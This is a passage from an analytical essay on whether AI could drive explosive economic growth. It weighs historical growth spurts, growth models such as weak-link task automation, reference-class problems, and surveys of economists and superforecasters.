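A boom in one country is also easier than a boom in the whole world. Japan and South Korea could import machinery and sell their products to much larger foreign markets, but the world as a whole has nobody to trade with. Pritchett and Summers calculated that if output per person kept rising by 9.7% a year in China and 6% in India, while total output in the rest of the world grew by 2%, world growth would be 3.5% a year in the first decade and 4.45% in the second. Two of the most impressive booms on record, in countries with over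 a third of the world's people, would have left growth in gross world product far below even 10%.

### Flowerings before industry

Growth that looked modern for a few decades also occurred long before modern industry. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, Goldstone (2002) calls such periods efflorescences, times when population, living standards, cities and technology all advanced together. The examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China, none of which led to an industrial society.

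The Dutch case has the best figures. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, uses reconstructed accounts for Holland, the richest province. Output per person there rose about 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, or 0.9% a year, while the population grew by 37%. That is nearly as fast as Britain's growth of 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913. The Dutch had improved their ships, fishing and farming, drained land, and used peat and wind for energy. They also took over much of northern Europe's trade when war ruined Antwerp.

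Then growth in output per person stopped. Total output kept rising until the 1640s, but population rose at least as fast. Output per person did not return to its 1590s level until the 1760s, and in the first years of the 1800s it was only 4.4% higher. Someone in the 1590s who extrapolated from the previous fifty years' growth would have predicted incomes more than six times as high by the early 1800s.

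The dates and rates are approximate. *Dating the Great Divergence* relies on averages over decades, which is sensible because the yearly estimates swing sharply. In the Dutch series, output per person falls by 15.6% in 1546 and rises by 24.2% in 1547. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* warns that the margins of error are too large to take such yearly figures literally.

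Song China was an earlier and larger case. Goldstone estimates that China's income per person in 1020 was within 10% of Britain's in 1650, though China had about 50 million people and Britain about 5 million. Chinese incomes then rose and fell for centuries. They reached the Song level again about 700 years later, with three times the population, but went no higher. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, estimate that productivity grew under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) but mostly fell under the Ming and Qing dynasties (from 1368). National estimates for China begin only in the Song period, so nobody can calculate an acceleration factor for the boom.

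### Why the flowerings faded

Goldstone gives two reasons why past growth spurts faded. First, a cluster of improvements raised output as it spread, but brought no further large gains once everyone had adopted it. In Holland, services rose from 48% of output in the 1540s to 65% in the 1560s, and the mix of activities then changed little for two centuries. Second, population growth used up the gains.

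Some past growth spurts faded because the population grew and absorbed the gains. That would probably not happen with AI, because birth rates now fall as countries get richer. Other spurts faded because a technology produced a large one-off gain and then stopped adding to growth. An AI boom could fade this way too, and its early years might look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration.

Goldstone pushes the population argument too far when he applies it to England's growth between 1650 and 1700. He calculates that if the population had grown by 0.6% a year instead of falling slightly, income per person would hardly have risen. This assumes that the extra people would have produced nothing.

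Goldstone and the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, whose estimates Goldstone uses for Britain, also disagree about what counts as fading. Broadberry (2020), replying to an early draft of Goldstone's article under the same main title, *Dating the Great Divergence*, separates spurts whose gains were later lost from spurts that ended in a plateau. Italy, Spain and China lost their gains, while Britain and Holland mostly kept theirs, so each of their new spurts started from a higher level. Goldstone thinks societies usually kept their gains for several generations. Broadberry objects that incomes would then have trended upwards through most of history, which they did not.

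When forecasting growth rates, a plateau still counts as the end of an acceleration, because growth falls back to about zero either way. Broadberry's distinction matters more for explaining why Britain eventually succeeded, since it suggests that earlier spurts helped later ones.

The spurts also affect the baseline growth rate. According to Goldstone, English output per person rose 135% between 1270 and 1750, but would have risen only 12% without the half-centuries after 1350 and 1650. Clancy's medieval baseline therefore averages one failed acceleration with centuries of almost no growth. A forecaster who divides by that average is treating the failed acceleration as part of normal growth, when it could also count as a precedent for accelerations that fade.

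### Counting only the survivors

The Industrial Revolution is famous because it lasted. If growth had stopped in 1830, historians would probably remember it as another golden age. A forecaster who builds a reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate a probability) from famous accelerations will find that nearly all of them lasted, because those that faded never became famous enough to be included.

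*Dating the Great Divergence* names seven possible additions: classical Athens, Rome in the second century, Song China, the Baghdad caliphate, medieval Europe, Renaissance Italy and Golden Age Holland. With industrial Britain, that makes eight accelerations, of which one lasted. In *Urbanization Citizenship and Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Goldstone discusses a chart of four commercial societies with successive periods of growth: Iraq under the Abbasid caliphs, Renaissance Italy, Holland and the United Kingdom. On that list, one of the four accelerations lasted.

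Neither figure is a reliable base rate. Even if the eight cases were independent draws, a 95% range for the chance that a spurt lasts would run from less than 1% to more than 50%. The list also includes only societies rich and literate enough to leave a record of their success, so counting forgotten spurts would lower the rate. The modern studies have a similar bias, because both exclude any boom shorter than eight years. Of the 69 accelerations that Hausmann and colleagues could follow for a further decade, growth was still 2% or more in 37, but all 69 had already survived the first eight years.

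Selection also affects the sceptics' evidence. Pritchett and Summers note that the leading countries' growth looks steady partly because a country counts as leading only if it kept growing. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890 and far richer than Sweden, but nobody now uses its growth as the frontier trend. This matters less for the United States, which was already among the richest countries in the late nineteenth century.

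Past growth spurts that faded are strong evidence against assuming that an acceleration will become a permanent new era. They do not weaken the argument that explosive growth is possible, since one success is enough to show that. They also matter less to forecasts that use the usual definitions of explosive growth, which require it to last only one to ten years. The Dutch spurt lasted fifty years, and ten years of 30% annual growth would make the world economy almost 14 times as large, even if growth then stopped.

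Counting also assumes that every spurt had the same chance of lasting, which Goldstone doubts. In his 2002 account, growth since 1800 has depended on engines that burn fossil fuels, science applied to practical problems, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood mechanics. He argues that these came together only in Britain and were unlikely to do so elsewhere. If he is right, Holland's chance of lasting growth was close to zero and Britain's was much higher than one in eight, so a forecaster needs to know which of them an AI boom would resemble.

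## Does AI share the causes of the earlier accelerations?

A forecaster who compares AI to industrial Britain rather than Golden Age Holland needs a reason to think AI would affect growth the way industrialisation did. The usual reason is that both remove a bottleneck. Land limited farming economies until coal and machines reduced the need for it, and labour limits modern economies in a similar way. If AI could do most of what workers do, it might remove that limit.

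### From land to labour

Before industrialisation, nearly all food, fuel, fibre and animal power came from land, so more people meant less land for each person. The relationship that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated from the Black Death implies that doubling the workforce cut wages by about 38% if nothing else changed.

Britain's population grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1800. Under the old relationship between population and wages, wages would have fallen by nearly a quarter, but they only stagnated. From about 1800, wages rose more in 60 years than in the previous 200. With more people and more capital, land should have become scarcer and rents should have risen sharply. Rents stayed almost flat, which suggests that the economy had come to depend less on land.

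Steam power is the obvious explanation, because a coal mine takes up far less land than the woods and pastures that would supply the same energy. The timing also fits, since the economic historians Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that being near a coalfield explains much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750. However, importing food in effect used land abroad, which could also have held British rents down, so flat rents alone don't prove that coal was responsible.

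People who see AI as the counterpart of the steam engine compare the years from 1600 to 1800 with those from 1970 to 2022. In the first period, towns and small-scale manufacturing grew while land still limited the economy. In the second, software grew while the economy still needed about as much labour as before.

For the parallel to hold, AI services would have to make up most of the economy, and their whole supply chain, from mines and chip factories to power stations, would have to run on very little labour. We cannot tell from current data how close this is. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and nobody has made a serious estimate of how much of the spending on AI ends up as wages. In the closest measure, the Stanford tracker's figure for electronics, labour's share has not fallen. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland had, so replacing it may take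 many inventions.

A close match would still not be enough to predict how fast growth would become. Once land mattered less, British output per person grew by only about 1% a year, because the economy still needed workers. An economy of AI workers would run into its own limits, perhaps energy, minerals or the time it takes to build factories, and we cannot estimate from British history how tight those would be. Removing a bottleneck is also not the only way to speed up an economy. The adoption of farming raised growth a great deal without making land less important.

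### When capital can do labour's work

The case that AI would accelerate growth is clearer in a standard formula for total output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, A is technology, and α is the weight on capital, say 0.4. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling capital raises output by only 32%. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are fewer workers per machine. Investment alone therefore cannot keep an economy growing.

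If machines can do everything workers do, an economy can build its own workforce. Doubling capital then doubles output, and the formula becomes Y = A × K. Growth no longer fades, and its rate is

g = s × A − δ

where s is the share of output invested and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

This growth is sustained but need not be fast. Suppose a country invests 20% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. Growth is then 3% a year. To reach 30%, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75.

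Much depends on how cheaply a machine can replace a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu made a rough estimate in 2023. Using a common guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, they calculated that computer hardware with the same capacity cost about $15,000. If software were as efficient as the brain, and such a system did as much work as an average American, growth would exceed 30% a year once the country invested about a fifth of its output, even without further improvement in technology.

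However, the estimate is very sensitive to the $15,000 cost of a digital worker. In the formula, growth is proportional to that cost raised to the power −0.7, so if the cost were ten times as high, growth would be about 6% a year, and less after allowing for wear. The estimate also covers only computing and electricity, but much of the economy's work is physical.

### A second loop through research

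AI could also do research. This would restore the old feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people, except that growth would add computers instead of people. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can buy. The exponent β measures how much output rises when K grows. Part of output funds research, which raises A. Ideas become harder to find as A grows, and estimates for the United States imply that doubling research eventually raises A by only about 25%.

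Growth speeds up if doubling both capital and research more than doubles output.

| Value of β | Output after doubling capital | Output after doubling research too | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, if workers are still needed | 1.32 times | 1.65 times | Growth fades unless population rises |
| 0.68 | 1.60 times | 2 times | Growth is steady |
| 1, if machines can replace workers | 2 times | 2.5 times | Growth accelerates |

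Growth accelerates when β plus the return to research, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 0.32, exceeds 1. The same equation therefore gives modest growth while people are the scarce input and explosive growth once they are not. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that this type of theory fits history well, because it accounts for the long acceleration, its end when birth rates fell, and the fact that long-run growth in total output has rarely exceeded the fastest population growth, about 3% a year.

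That record is the best reason to think AI shares a cause with the earlier accelerations, though it is only as reliable as the early population figures.

In its reply, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected that the simplest models are highly sensitive to β, with growth eventually fading if β is slightly below 1 and output growing towards infinity if it is slightly above. Adding research partly answers this objection, because any β above 0.68 is then enough. But the Foundation also doubted that the return to research would stay at 0.32 once AI researchers became plentiful. It expected the return to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, and with no return to research, β would have to be above 1 for growth to accelerate. This second objection is hard to dismiss because nobody has observed an economy where the number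 of researchers could double every year.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) later extended the condition to economies where several kinds of research feed into one another and further feedback loops run through total output. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this theory to ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own development. They trace each path by which better algorithms lead to the discovery of still better ones, and multiply the strengths of the links along it. If the products for all the paths add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without extra people or computing power.

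For example, suppose that improving algorithms by 1% directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.6%, and that the more capable AI this produces raises it by another 0.3%. The total is 0.9%, so the growth rate of algorithms slowly falls. If the contribution from AI grew to 0.5%, the total would be 1.1% and the growth rate would rise on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback from better AI to more productive research seems to be getting stronger. Both numbers are rough, and a shortage of computing power or data could weaken the feedback again.

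Faster progress in AI would still have to reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. During those years, American output per person continued to grow at close to its usual rate.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, who developed the theory in which growth depends on research and population, is also a leading proponent of the opposing argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. Growth has been steady for most of that time, and anyone who bases a forecast on automation has to explain why.

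Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain it by what they call weak links. Production takes many tasks, and none of them can fully make up for the lack of another. A restaurant with unlimited ingredients and one cook can serve only as many meals as the cook can prepare. In their model, output is

Y = (sum of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount done of each task and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks hold back the rest.

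With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task starts at 2, output is 1. Raising the first task tenfold, to 20, increases output to 1.82, and raising it to infinity increases output only to 2.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the limits even tighter. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so at that value unlimited free software would add less than 1% to output. If all the thinking work that AI might take over, which they put at a third of GDP, became unlimited and free, output would rise by less than 20%.

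These examples leave out what happens to the displaced workers. In the two-task case, if everyone who had worked on the first task moved to the second and doubled its output to 4, total output would rise to 4 instead of 2. Weak links limit the total gain, but even a one-off gain can mean fast growth if automation proceeds quickly. By their formula, making 95% of tasks infinitely productive would raise output about 3.6-fold, which is nearly 7% a year if it takes 20 years and almost 14% if it takes ten.

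### Automation since 1950

To estimate how fast automation has advanced, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks that have long been essential in each industry and judge what share of them machines performed in each period. For American business as a whole, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement". Combining it with official data, they estimate that machines got better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. In computer manufacturing, the gap was 9.5 points.

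On these figures, the main benefit of automation is that it moves tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, even if the machines already in use had improved as fast as they actually did.

The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers about how fast tasks moved to machines. If the rate had been half what those answers indicate, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1 points. A forecast based on this history therefore depends on a rate that nobody has measured directly.

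Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation speeds up research, and research makes more automation possible. In one case, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. They also vary whether machines can eventually do every task.

| March 2026 draft | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
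|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can do every task | Explodes in the distant future | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If people must always do some tasks | Eventually falls to a low rate | Eventually falls to a low rate |

In the slower case, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be if growth stayed at 2%. Growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines can eventually do everything or a few tasks always need people, so one could not tell from slow growth during that time whether an explosion was coming.

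The paper's numbers have changed as it has developed. Presenting *A.I. and Our Economic Future* in May, Charles Jones (2026) put growth in the faster case at 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. He said growth could explode, "but slowly", because the economy has to automate most of its weak links first. The paper became a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November, retitled *Past Automation and Future AI*.

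The faster case starts at 4.2%, more than double the actual rate of frontier growth, because it applies the computer industry's progress to everything from the first year. It is best read as a test of how much weak links can slow an extreme improvement in machines, and they slow it by a few decades.

### Is there anything about AI in the model?

Dominic Coey replied to an earlier draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). The draft's slower forecast put output only 4% higher by 2040. Coey praised the paper's account of past automation but argued that nothing about the model was particularly "AI", because a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years earlier.

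One of his objections is to the model's treatment of research, in which new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, so the hardest tasks stay hardest. In practice, companies have the most to gain from automating whatever holds them back. On Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, high British wages gave inventors a similar incentive to save labour. If AI research concentrated on these weak links, they would disappear sooner than past averages suggest.

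Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves other technologies, such as tractors. The model leaves out the loops that Cunningham and colleagues study. AI could also change quantities that the model holds fixed, for example by making it easier for scientists to build on earlier discoveries.

Coey's suggestion of adding a stock of "digital workers" would probably change less. Machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, and investment can already produce more machines. The effect depends on whether digital workers could do the last few tasks that machines cannot, and calling them workers does not show that they could. Coey accepts the familiar reply that "it takes a model to beat a model", and he has not built one.

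Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a more direct challenge. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, the value of σ for human work would hardly matter, because energy and equipment would be the weak links instead.

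Both sides can use the same equations, and they disagree mainly about robots and timing. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI, so they cannot rule out the faster view. But a forecast that general-purpose robots will arrive within four years needs separate evidence, because rapid progress on computer-based tasks is only indirect evidence that robots will be able to do physical work such as wiring and nursing.

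### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas, who doubt that growth will reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years, list five assumptions that would all have to hold for it to do so:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. There are customers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
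4. AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second is Baumol's cost disease again. If automation made clothes and software almost free, spending might move to housing in good locations, live performances or care from another person.

The third concerns incomes. Workers who lose their wages cannot buy the new output, so the owners of machines, or governments, would have to spend or invest in their place. Standard models assume they do. That assumption could fail badly over a decade, for instance if firms held back from building factories because they did not know who their customers would be.

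If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be only about 33%. But they are not independent, because fast automation across the economy would make automated research more likely, and firms would invest more if they expected that automation.

The fifth condition is also stronger than some models need. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with digital workers, growth reaches 30% with no new technology because the workforce grows so fast. The fourth differs from the others because it describes an accident that could interrupt growth, and an economy could suffer serious attacks and still grow quickly. The argument depends mostly on the first two conditions. If automation is not broad, or if spending shifts to whatever machines cannot do, neither of the other mechanisms can raise total output very far.

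### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, show how much the pace of automation matters. Their model again treats tasks as weak links, with σ at 0.5, yet growth reaches about 15% a year by 2030 in the extreme scenario. In Jones's slower projection with Tonetti, growth doesn't reach 2.5% until 2075.

The reason is that the two models treat automation differently. Jones and Tonetti derive its future pace from the past. Korinek and colleagues instead assume a pace and work out the consequences. They say their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

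| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI by 2030 | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Growth by 2030 | 2.4% a year | 5.4% a year | 15.4% a year |

The task shares come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

Five inputs define each scenario. Three of them determine most of the productivity gain: the share of tasks that AI could affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much it cuts the cost each time. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the work in them, and each use cuts costs by about 36%. Labour receives 60% of national income, so the gain in productivity is roughly

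0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

where 0.45 is the cost saving in logarithms. Because the inputs multiply, small changes add up. If each of the last three were half as large again, the gain would more than triple, to about 11%.

The other two inputs are the share of AI use that replaces workers instead of helping them, and the number of new tasks that appear for people. These also affect total output, because machines that replace workers attract investment. In the substantial scenario, extra capital accounts for more of the 8.3% than the productivity gain does. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

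How quickly people adopt AI is the input that engineers control least. Korinek told Michigan Public for *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is. A forecaster can therefore be confident about the technology but very unsure about growth.

Research adds little in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because discoveries take time to accumulate and laboratories still need physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and think their figure is probably too low. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics.

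The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth without either of the feedback loops that make growth explosive in other models. Growth surges because AI automates a great deal of office work within a few years, and almost all of the surge comes after 2027. The share of tasks that AI affects and its spread among users both follow S-shaped curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Unless robots or automated research sustained it, growth would slow again once AI had spread through most office work. A single year at 15% would be weak evidence that the economy had entered a new era.

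### Where the baseline goes

Models like these don't need an acceleration factor, such as Victorian growth divided by medieval growth, so errors in estimates of English incomes for 1252 don't affect their results. They also don't need a scaling rule, because their equations determine whether a new technology adds to growth or multiplies it.

Models of AI's effect on growth also depend on a choice of baseline. Korinek and colleagues assume that GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI and add its effects to that. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 for the return to research describes a modern economy with human researchers. Jones and Tonetti's forecast for 2040 ranges from a little over 2% to nearly 10%, depending on whether they use American business since 1950 or the computer industry as the reference class.

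The new choices can be as sensitive as the old ones. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when the last tasks pass to machines only gradually, long-run growth in output per person is

g = Φn ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is 1 or more, growth explodes. The value of Φ depends on how fast the share of tasks that still need people is shrinking. The next table applies their approximate formula for Φ with population growth of 1% a year.

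| Yearly fall in the share of tasks needing people | Φ | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 0.57 | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 0.88 | 7% |
| 1.7%, the estimate for American business | 0.98 | 41% |
| 2% | 1.12 | Explosive |
| 4%, the estimate for computers | 2.07 | Explosive |

Jones and Tonetti's more exact calculation for American business gives a Φ of 0.95 and long-run growth of 19%. A difference of 0.03 in Φ accounts for the gap between 19% and 41%, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Dividing by medieval growth of 0.07% caused the same problem. The economy approaches these rates so slowly that the uncertainty hardly affects a forecast for 2040, but it makes the model nearly useless for predicting long-run growth.

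The models do improve on the bare analogy in one respect, because statisticians can track the share of tasks that machines perform, the spread of AI among firms and labour's share of income every year, whereas estimates of medieval incomes will never get much better. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets visitors enter their own assumptions about AI and see the resulting growth, so two people who disagree can find out which assumption divides them. For growth in the 2030s, it will usually be how soon machines can do the work that still needs people, and neither the Industrial Revolution nor the last 150 years shows when that will happen.

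## How do forecasters weigh these precedents, and what do they predict?

Forecasters disagree widely about which past events AI most resembles. The median economist in a 2026 survey expected American growth of 2.5% a year, while one published model projects world growth of 30% a year by 2035.

### The reference class problem

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a reference class of similar past cases, but every case fits several reference classes. A life insurer could put the same customer among 60-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners, and each group has a different death rate. Using the narrowest group doesn't help, because so few 60-year-old marathon runners smoke that the insurer would have hardly any deaths to count.

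The narrowest reference class for advanced AI would be technologies that can do most human work. No past technology belongs to that class, so forecasters have to use a broader one.

| AI counted as | Past cases | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy | Electricity, computers, the internet | Frontier growth stayed near 2% a year in the long run, with temporary booms | About one extra percentage point of growth for a decade or so |
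| An industrial revolution | Britain | Growth in output per person rose from 0.07% to 1.02% a year | Growth of 3% to 29% a year, depending on the scaling rule |
| A change of growth era | Farming, industry | Two changes in about 27 doublings of world output | Roughly a 26% chance of another change by 2100 |

The last row uses the chance of about 7% per doubling from Hanson's growth eras, with output doubling every 20 years from 2022.

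These classes overlap. Steam power was a general-purpose technology that helped drive an industrial revolution, and that revolution began a new growth era. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore does not by itself justify expecting modest growth. A forecaster would also need to know how often such technologies change the long-run growth rate, and that depends on which technologies are counted. Of steam, electricity, cars, computers and the internet, only steam accompanied a large and lasting acceleration, or one in five. Adding printing, the compass and the railway would lower that share, and there is no agreed list.

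### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a more disciplined way to use precedents in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). Experts list as many similar past cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and record how each turned out. Someone else then uses those answers to make the forecast, which makes it harder for experts to pick a precedent that suits their existing opinion.

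Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts using their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies they were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

The result favours using several precedents over relying on the Industrial Revolution alone, but it may not apply well to growth. The experts were choosing between a few decisions in a kind of situation that recurs often, whereas there have been very few industrial revolutions and nobody alive has direct experience of one.

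Economists who forecast AI's effects from history usually rely on one or two cases. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects several examples. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points a year if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matched the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Goldman Sachs expects just under 1.5 points over ten years, and compares this to the boosts that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Broadband added about one point to US growth in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy.

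Even forecasters who agree that AI is a general-purpose technology can expect boosts that differ by a factor of nearly two. The past booms they cite also came after delays, which are easy to leave out. Aghion and Bunel start the electricity-sized boost in 2024, although they note that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity. Goldman Sachs finds that productivity booms have started about 20 years after the breakthrough, once roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. If generative AI took 20 to 30 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its boom would start in the 2040s or early 2050s. Businesses may well adopt AI faster than they adopted electric motors, but a forecaster who uses the size of a past boom without its delay should explain why.

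### The argument from ignorance

Davidson's "ignorance story" is meant to avoid the choice of a reference class. Since growth has risen many times over and nobody is sure why, a forecaster should give some probability to another large rise, even without a theory of how AI affects growth. The argument relies on so few assumptions that most disputes about the data don't undermine it.

The argument's weakness is that a forecaster who doesn't know why growth rose in the past can't say how likely it is to rise again. Counting the two past changes of era by calendar time instead of doublings cuts the chance of another from about 30% a century to 1 in 10,000. The forecaster also can't say which direction growth will go, and so has no grounds for ruling out a century of stagnation.

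The argument also doesn't depend on AI, and an economist could have made it in 1926. Growth did not explode in the following hundred years, which is only weak evidence against a probability of 10% or 25%. But an argument that was equally good in 1926 can't be a reason to expect an explosion in the 2030s in particular.

Economists do know something about what drives growth. A forecaster who accepts that growth depends on the number of people producing ideas should think another acceleration unlikely if people remain the main source of ideas, and much more likely if machines take over. The probability then depends on what AI can do, a question the ignorance argument was meant to avoid.

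### Two precedents in one climate model

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, explicitly compare two precedents for AI's effect on growth. They add AI to DICE, Nordhaus's model of how the economy and the climate affect each other, and run it once with an effect about as large as that of earlier information technology and once with an effect comparable to that of an industrial revolution. The table shows their results assuming governments do little to cut emissions.

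| | No AI | Like information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person in 2100 | 1.8% a year | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂ a year) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 because of AI | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Damage from one more tonne of CO₂ in 2100 | $492 | $376 | $4,107 |

The choice even reverses AI's effect on the last row, the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. With modest growth, AI reduces this damage by helping people adapt to a warmer climate. With faster growth, emissions rise so much that the damage is over eight times as high as without AI.

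Ye and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations to show the uncertainty around each path. The simulations vary how far AI helps with adaptation, how quickly its own carbon intensity falls, and how much its applications cut emissions, but they don't vary the precedent. The ranges around each path are therefore much too narrow for anyone who doesn't already know which kind of technology AI is.

Ye and colleagues' "industrial revolution" case is fairly mild. They describe it as explosive growth and as consistent with historical industrial revolutions, but its 4.1% growth rate is only 2.3 times the 1.8% rate without AI. It also doesn't match the British acceleration, which would raise growth from 1.8% to about 26% if repeated as a ratio, or to about 2.8% if repeated as a difference. They present their two cases as upper and lower bounds, but several published estimates are far above the 4.1% upper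 bound.

### The 2022 tournament

Another way to weigh precedents is to ask many people for probabilities, since each person can combine the precedents privately. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 AI experts. It asked them dozens of questions, including how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100.

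Clancy recounts in Asterisk that the median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. The organisers then tried to bring the groups together. Participants read one another's arguments, had incentives to explain their own reasoning, and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the experts' was still 25%, so the gap had widened from a factor of five to a factor of ten.

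The organisers suspected that participants had been too busy with other questions to engage properly. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views on AI spent 20 to 80 hours over two months studying each other's arguments. They had to summarise the main ones to the other side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

The choice of reference class could produce a gap of this size, even between forecasters who accept the same history. The experts' 25% is close to the 26% that comes from counting changes of growth era by doublings of output. A forecaster who gave that class a weight of one tenth, and thought ordinary technologies would never cause such growth, would arrive at 2.6%, close to the superforecasters' median. The match with the actual forecasts may well be a coincidence.

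Participants in these forecasts also could not learn from their mistakes, however much they debated, because the question stays open until 2100 if no such year occurs. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the question of how capable AI will become from the question of how much a given level of capability would change the economy. Most forecasts combine the two. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

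Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at the task as people are today.

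The groups gave similar chances of moderate or rapid AI progress: economists 61%, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. The median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. That is above the usual official and private forecasts of around 2%, but far below the 10% to 30% that some well-known figures in AI have predicted.

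Economists expected only modestly faster growth even if AI progressed rapidly. In that scenario, their median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5% a year, and the experts' was around 4%. Growth of 3.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey. American growth last averaged more than 3.5% over ten years in 1992–2001.

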